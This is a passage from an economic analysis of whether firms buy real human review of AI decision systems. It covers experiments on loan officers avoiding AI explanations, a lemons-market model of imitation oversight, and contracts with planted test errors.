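For an insurer, L can even be negative. If its software wrongly refuses a €500 claim and the patient, like most, doesn't appeal, the insurer keeps €500. If we count only claim payments, a reviewer who corrects wrongful denials costs the insurer money, and one who catches more of them costs it more. Only lawsuits, regulatory action or lost customers would make L positive.

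Counting the harm to the people affected makes good review much more valuable, but poor review can still produce a net loss. Suppose each mistake costs the applicant €1,000 on top of the bank's €500, so that L and M are both €1,500. With a correction rate of 40%, the benefit per review rises from €2.25 to €12.75. With a rate of 20%, each review still loses €2.25, because the reviewers' new mistakes also harm applicants. High stakes are therefore a reason to improve the quality of review, not only to increase the amount.

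If the harm isn't the same for both kinds of mistake, the result changes again. When the reviewers' new mistakes harm only the bank, for example because they approve loans that the borrowers later fail to repay in full, M stays at €500. Even the weaker reviewers are then worth €7.25 per case to the bank and the applicants together, although the bank alone still loses €2.75. A law that requires review makes sense in such a case, since the bank would not choose it. (A default can harm the borrower too, so a real calculation would have to include that.)

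Both calculations still leave out some harms, such as the blame that falls on reviewers and the repeated rejection of applicants whom several employers screen with the same model. Fines and damages make the buyer count part of the harm to others, but only if someone can establish what happened. A firm that keeps few records may be harder to sue, so poor logging can lower its expected losses and make review look less worthwhile. Courts can remove that advantage by requiring the firm to prove that its review was real, as the Amsterdam court did with Uber.

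Logs can also benefit firms that never paid for them. After the State Department reported its suspicions, Microsoft found 21 other organisations whose email the hackers had read. The log the department had paid for protected them too. Buyers who consider only their own benefit have no reason to count the benefit to others, which is an argument for including basic logs in the price of every plan.

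## How firms choose between closely supervised and cheaper automated systems

The break-even calculation for human review assumes that the buyer wants to know how often a system is wrong and why. Experiments by the economist Alex Chan suggest that people paid to make profitable loans sometimes prefer not to find out why.

### Predictions without explanations

Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, had people act as loan officers and decide on real $10,000 loans from a private American lender. The 2,512 participants, a count given in *Employees Aren’t Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026), reviewed pairs of applications from unemployed people. In each pair, an AI system put one applicant's risk of default below 10% and the other's above 90%. Participants could follow the AI's assessment and approve only the safer loan, or override it and approve both.

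The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* describes a study in which some participants received a fixed bonus of 50 cents, while others received a dollar if the borrower repaid. When they had the choice, about 80% of participants looked at the risk scores, but only about 45% looked at the explanation.

Participants who received the repayment bonus asked for the scores more often but were 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation, according to Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI*, a summary of the paper. The gap was about ten points when Chan presented the explanation as a fairness audit. It almost disappeared when Chan replaced the applicants' race and gender with an arbitrary detail, which was whether a phone number was odd or even in the plan registered as *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (Chan, 2025). If participants had skipped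 explanations only to save time, this change should have made little difference.

When an explanation showed that race and gender had raised an applicant's estimated risk, participants acting as loan officers were 7.4 percentage points more likely to treat the two borrowers equally. Altiorem gives this as a relative increase of 40.6%, which implies a rise from about 18% to 26%. People who expect to feel obliged to risk their bonus can avoid that obligation by not viewing the explanation. Other participants, who could cut the loan officers' pay, imposed 51% higher penalties on those who had chosen not to learn whether race and gender mattered.

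A lending manager whose bonus depends on low defaults has a similar reason to buy accurate scores without explanations. The Consumer Credit Directive bans tying pay to the number of accepted applications, but the ban doesn't seem to cover bonuses for repaid loans.

Chan's other experiment removed the moral conflict. Under the plan in *Value of AI Explanations* (Chan, 2025), 1,000 people would predict whether a past borrower had repaid a loan that an AI had labelled high-risk. They could bid for a one-line explanation naming the main factor behind the label. They would then learn for free that the borrower's two-year employment gap was due to a training course, not a dismissal.

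This information made the explanation more valuable. Participants could largely disregard the label if the gap was the main reason for it, but otherwise had no such reason to doubt it. Yet their bids for the explanation fell by 25.6%. Bids rose, by 23.7%, only after a short tutorial on this logic.

The loan officer who knows about an applicant's parental leave is in the same position. If a bank decides which system to buy by asking its officers whether they want explanations, it may therefore undervalue explanations when officers have information the model lacks.

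These participants were members of the public with about a dollar at stake, and none of them was buying software for a company. A regulated lender also has to give refused applicants reasons, regardless of what its managers want to know.

### What managers say they want

Gieselmann, Erdsiek and colleagues (2025), in *Do managers accept artificial intelligence?*, studied people closer to the decision to buy. In four studies, 2,025 people with management experience in Germany and Britain read descriptions of AI tools, which ranged from ones that only monitored information to ones that carried out decisions themselves. According to Lau, in *Human Resources, Non-Human Decisions*, three of the studies compared human resources with finance, and the fourth compared human resources with marketing.

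Managers saw more risk in AI for human resources and were less willing to invest in it. In every business area, acceptance fell sharply when a tool carried out decisions without prior human control. Chief executives and department heads in the fourth study gave similar answers.

The managers objected to software that acts without anyone's approval. By that standard, a tool that recommends rejecting an applicant and waits for a recruiter to click "confirm" is acceptable, even if the recruiter confirms every recommendation. The studies also set no price for human approval, so they don't show how many managers would still want it if they knew the cost.

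An older experiment suggests that people value some control but don't care much how much they have. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked participants to forecast students' test scores using either a statistical model or their own judgment. About a third chose the model when they could not change its forecasts, compared with about three quarters when they could adjust them slightly. In a further experiment, a much tighter limit on the adjustments made little difference. A vendor could therefore win customers with an override button that reviewers rarely use or can use only within narrow limits.

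When interpretability and accuracy conflict, people tend to choose accuracy. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger et al., 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people. Participants considered it especially important to understand AI decisions when the stakes were high or resources were scarce, but they also gave up interpretability for accuracy under those conditions. They were judging AI as members of the public, and a firm that has to defend its decisions in court may choose differently.

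A German experiment was designed to test more directly how firms trade off human supervision against cost. In *Determinants of AI Adoption among Workers and Firms*, Ehrgott, Hottenrott and Lergetporer (2025) planned to survey 4,000 firms and 8,000 workers in October and November 2025. Each firm chooses five times between two hypothetical AI applications, and each worker chooses ten times. The applications are described by eight attributes, including total costs (low, medium or high) and the person's role ("active decision-maker/supervisor" or "passive observer"). The registration describes the design but contains no results.

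Researchers usually analyse such choices by giving each option a value V and estimating the probability that a firm picks option A:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(V_A − V_B)))

Suppose an active supervisor adds 0.4 to an application's value, and moving from low to medium costs subtracts 0.5. A supervised application at medium cost then has a value 0.1 lower than an unsupervised one at low cost, and 47.5% of firms choose the supervised one. The results could show whether firms value supervision more than one step in cost, but not how much it is worth to them in euros, because the steps have no amounts attached. Firms may also disagree about whether "total costs" include the supervisor's salary.

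If each choice varies two of the eight attributes and every pair is equally likely, only about 700 of the firms' 20,000 choices will vary both the person's role and the cost, and so directly test the trade-off between them. The researchers can still estimate the two effects separately and compare them.

### Real purchases

None of these experiments involved a firm spending its own money on oversight. Very little evidence of that kind exists, and two of the earlier cases come closest to it.

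The managers surveyed by Gieselmann and colleagues were most cautious about AI in human resources. Yet the employers in the pymetrics study very likely let the software's rejections stand without further review. Managers may be less cautious in practice than they say they are when they receive 2,400 applications for one position. Another possible explanation is that these employers were never offered a version with human review at a price they could compare.

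The other case is Microsoft's mailbox log, which the US State Department had paid for but few, if any, of the other victims had. But the log came in a package with other features, so we can't tell from the purchases how much anyone valued the log itself.

Better evidence would require a vendor to sell the same system with and without human review, randomly vary the price difference, and publish how many customers chose each version. Vendors can run such tests privately but have little reason to share the results with competitors.

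### How poor oversight could drive out good

A bank can compare two vendors' prices in a minute, but it may take a year to find out whether their reviewers catch mistakes. In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), the economist George Akerlof showed what can happen in such a market, taking used cars as his example. Buyers who can't distinguish good cars from bad ones will pay only an average price, so owners of good cars don't sell, and the average quality of the cars for sale falls.

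Suppose vendors of AI decision systems offer human review as part of the service. Real review costs a vendor €10 per decision and is worth €14 to the buyer. A service whose reviewers approve everything costs €4 to provide and is worth €6, because the buyer still gets the software. If λ is the share of vendors that sell the imitation, a buyer who can't tell the difference will pay at most

(1 − λ) × 14 + λ × 6

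If imitations make up 60% of the market, buyers will pay at most €9.20 per decision. Vendors that provide real review then lose at least 80 cents per decision and withdraw, after which buyers will pay no more than €6. Nobody sells real review, even though buyers would have paid €10 or more for it. In this example, real review survives only if imitations make up no more than half the market.

Better information about the quality of human review will change what a firm buys only if the firm wants real review. An insurer that saves money on every wrongful denial may be happy with reviewers who approve whatever the automated system decides. It could know the review was superficial and buy it anyway. Patients, unlike the insurer, can't see how good the review is, and they usually have no say in the purchase.

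Oversight also differs from used cars in that its quality depends partly on the buyer. A vendor can supply an excellent review screen and a complete log, but if the bank gives each officer 400 files a day, the officers will have little time to review each one. The vendor therefore can't promise good oversight on its own, and a disappointed bank can't easily tell whether the software or its own staffing is to blame.

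### An experiment with hidden quality

*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with a small market for AI systems of unknown quality. The 330 online participants each faced 30 decisions about skin cancer images, loan applications and hotel reviews. They could make each decision themselves or delegate it to one of ten AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad.

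Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others also saw an accuracy label, which was high for every good system but also for a third of the bad ones. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a system with a high label is good:

(1 − λ) / ((1 − λ) + λ/3)

| Bad systems out of ten | Chance that a system with a high label is good | Extra correct answers per ten decisions with labels |
|---|---|---|
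| 3 | 88% | 1.2 |
| 6 | 67% | 0.8 |
| 9 | 25% | 0.3 (not statistically significant) |

Without labels, participants picked bad systems about as often as they would have by choosing at random. They learned after each decision whether it had been correct, but their estimates of how many systems were bad hardly improved. Firms buying oversight would probably learn more slowly, because they can't check whether every decision was correct. A bank, for example, never finds out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid.

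Labels helped participants avoid bad systems but didn't make them delegate more often. When nine systems were bad, participants who saw labels and those who saw only names both still delegated about a third of their decisions. A system picked at random in that market is right only 22.5% of the time, much worse than a coin toss. Akerlof's buyers protect themselves by paying less or staying away, but many of these participants did neither, so the sellers of bad systems would have done well.

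Another group had full information about one good AI system and nine bad ones, so they could always identify the good one. They still delegated only 58% of their decisions to AI, although few of them could have matched its 90% accuracy. Disclosure can help buyers avoid bad products without persuading them to buy good ones.

The experiment can't show good vendors leaving the market, because the researchers fixed the price and the supply of systems. It also defined quality by accuracy and training data, not oversight. The accuracy label was useful because most bad systems lacked it, and Bayes' rule suggests that an oversight label would have to meet the same condition. If every vendor can truthfully advertise "a human in the loop", the λ/3 in the formula becomes λ, and with six bad systems out of ten, the chance of picking a good one stays at 40%. Buyers would learn much more from a published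 rate at which reviewers catch planted errors.

### When buyers can see what they get

Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues (2022), in *Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers*, modelled the opposite situation, in which customers can see the quality of both products before they choose. Two firms compete with AI-based products such as loans. Leaving aside a constant that is the same for both firms, a customer's satisfaction with a product is

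θq − p − t(1 − ξ)d

Here q is the product's quality, θ is how much this customer cares about quality, and p is the price. The last term is the loss from a poor explanation. It depends on the share of the decision explained, ξ (from 0 to 1), and on the distance d between the firm's style of explanation and the one that suits the customer, while t is how much a good fit matters. With t = €10 and d = 0.5, a customer who gets no explanation loses the equivalent of €5. If the firm explains 80% of the decision, the loss falls to €1.

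If customers differ mainly in how much they care about quality, both firms will willingly offer whatever level of explanation the regulator suggests, so a legal requirement would have no further effect. If customers differ mainly in which explanations suit them, at most one firm, the one with the better product, offers explanations voluntarily.

The researchers found that requiring firms to explain everything can leave both firms and customers worse off. At ξ = 1, the last term disappears for both firms, so neither has customers who prefer its style of explanation. The firms then compete on price until they can no longer recover what they spent on quality, and may leave the market. In general, though, the best mandatory level of explanation left society at least as well off as voluntary explanations, and often better off.

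The model fits human review poorly. Explanations cost nothing in the model, whereas reviewers' salaries are the main cost of a supervised package. The model also assumes that the people who value explanations are the customers, which is true of borrowers comparing banks but not of job applicants, who don't choose the employer's software. Since customers in the model see quality perfectly, it neither supports nor refutes Akerlof's argument. It does suggest that if regulators made the quality of oversight visible, competition could reduce the need for other regulation.

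### What a banker's name is worth

Customers can also give firms a reason to pay for human staff. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2021 field experiment at two branches of a large German savings bank. A neural network trained on about a million past loans assessed whether personal loans were good investments. It predicted defaults correctly 73% of the time on loans it hadn't seen. Twenty-seven bankers made recommendations before and after seeing the network's risk ratings.

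The researchers recruited 137 customers visiting the branches and analysed the answers of 130. For each of ten loans, customers had €100 to invest and made a first decision without advice. They then received advice from the AI alone, from a banker working with the AI, or from a banker whose use of the AI the researchers didn't mention. At least a tenth of the participants would receive the real proceeds of one of their decisions.

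For four of the loans, the AI alone and the banker working with the AI gave identical advice. Customers followed it 79% of the time when it came from the banker and the AI, and 68% of the time when it came from the AI alone. Across all ten loans, customers were also more likely to follow the banker and the AI, after allowing for differences in the advice. The effect was stronger for riskier investments.

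The banker's involvement did not make the advice more accurate. The bankers' final recommendations were right three percentage points less often than the AI's alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Customers were about as likely to follow the advice when they thought a banker had worked alone, so their response didn't depend on believing that a person and a machine make a better team. A follow-up online experiment suggested that emotional trust was the reason.

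A bank could therefore earn back part of a banker's salary because customers are more willing to take its advice. Customers can see that a person is involved, which works against the spiral in Akerlof's market, but they can't see whether that person corrects anything. A banker who approved every recommendation without reading it would presumably have inspired the same trust at a lower cost. Yang and colleagues note that the effect works "for better or worse", since customers would also follow bad advice more readily.

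The effect should be strongest where people can take their business elsewhere. Customers can ignore an investment recommendation they distrust, but job applicants have no such choice about a rejection. Insurance falls in between. UnitedHealth's promise that physicians would make the decisions may have helped to sell its policies, even if the company broke that promise, as the patients suing it allege.

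### Reports, contracts and insurers

Most information about oversight inside firms comes from the firms themselves. In a McKinsey survey from July 2024, published as *The state of AI* in March 2025, 27% of respondents whose organisations used generative AI said employees checked all of its output before use, and a similar share said employees checked a fifth of it or less. The survey is more than two years old and covers all kinds of content, from marketing texts to chatbot replies, so it gives little idea of how lenders review scores.

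A more basic problem is that such reports may be inaccurate. The recruiters and bankers in the European Commission's experiment could not accurately report their own reliance on the AI, and a compliance manager answering for 200 reviewers is unlikely to do better. Where human involvement exempts a firm from other duties, as in California, the manager also has a reason to overstate it.

A contract can require a vendor to back its claims with evidence. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires a bank that buys software for a critical or important function to secure rights of access, inspection and audit. In March 2025, a group supported by the European Commission published model clauses for public buyers, including a version for high-risk AI that covers human oversight and record-keeping. A small employer that signs up for hiring software online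 usually has to accept the vendor's terms, but it may still benefit if the vendor has already built better logs for a large bank and finds it cheaper to give every customer the same product.

Contracts can also let buyers tell good vendors from bad ones. Suppose the vendor supplies the reviewers, and the buyer slips a fictitious application with a planted error into every twenty files. Reviewers who read the files miss 40% of these errors, and those who approve nearly everything miss 90%. The vendor charges €20 per file and promises to pay the buyer €400 for each error its reviewers miss.

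| | Real review | Imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Price per file | €20 | €20 |
| Cost of the service | €10 | €4 |
| Expected payments for missed errors | €8 | €18 |
| Vendor's profit | €2 | −€2 |

After these payments, real review costs the buyer €12 per file, less than the €14 it is worth, and vendors of imitation review have no reason to offer the same guarantee. The buyer has to write the fictitious applications itself and keep them secret, because otherwise the vendor could warn its reviewers. The guarantee also doesn't work if the buyer employs the reviewers, because the vendor would then be paying for the buyer's understaffing.

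In that more common arrangement, the contract has to say who pays when a wrong decision gets past the bank's officer. The vendor will argue that the officer was inattentive, while the bank will point to a confusing screen. A log of what the officer saw can help settle the dispute, so both sides should agree on what it records before either knows whose case it will support.

Insurers could demand the same evidence, but so far they have focused more on the models. The reinsurer Munich Re has sold guarantees of AI performance since 2018, for which it examines how well a model predicts. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude claims arising from generative AI from general liability cover. A firm with this exclusion must bear those losses itself or find other cover, which gives it a stronger reason to prevent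 them, but the exclusion applies regardless of how good its reviewers are or whether it has any.

An insurance discount for good oversight would reward firms that supervise their AI systems well, but only large policies justify the cost of checking that oversight. If an insurer expects a bank's AI decisions to cause €200,000 in claims a year, and effective review would prevent 40% of them, the insurer could save €80,000, enough to cover the €14,400 test with planted errors and a substantial discount. For a small lender with €5,000 in expected claims, the test would cost more than seven times what review could save. The insurer would probably use a questionnaire instead, and the lender would learn which answers earn the discount.

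### Buying before December 2027

For standard software, the exemption for AI systems already on the EU market before 2 December 2027 mainly gives vendors, rather than buyers, a reason to hurry, because later buyers of the same model are also exempt. A bank that orders a custom model would have to complete the project before the deadline to benefit, because that model won't already be on the market.

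Vendors may respond by launching products early and then changing their designs as little as possible. For several years, buyers could choose between older models without the Act's oversight features and newer ones with them, at different prices. If few buyers can judge what the features are worth, the older models will have the kind of advantage Akerlof described.

A bank saves less than it might expect by choosing an older system whose vendor never had to provide an override function or a log. Refused applicants keep their rights under the Consumer Credit Directive, and courts can still ask the bank to show that its officers actually made the decisions. The bank would have to meet these demands with the older software. If it builds the override function and log itself, it takes on costs that the vendor of a newer model would have spread over all its customers.

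Keeping an old design can also become expensive. A single default costs the example bank more than the European Commission's highest estimate of the Act's recurring yearly cost per system. If the old model misses just one more bad loan a year than a redesigned one would, the bank loses more than it saved by avoiding the redesign.
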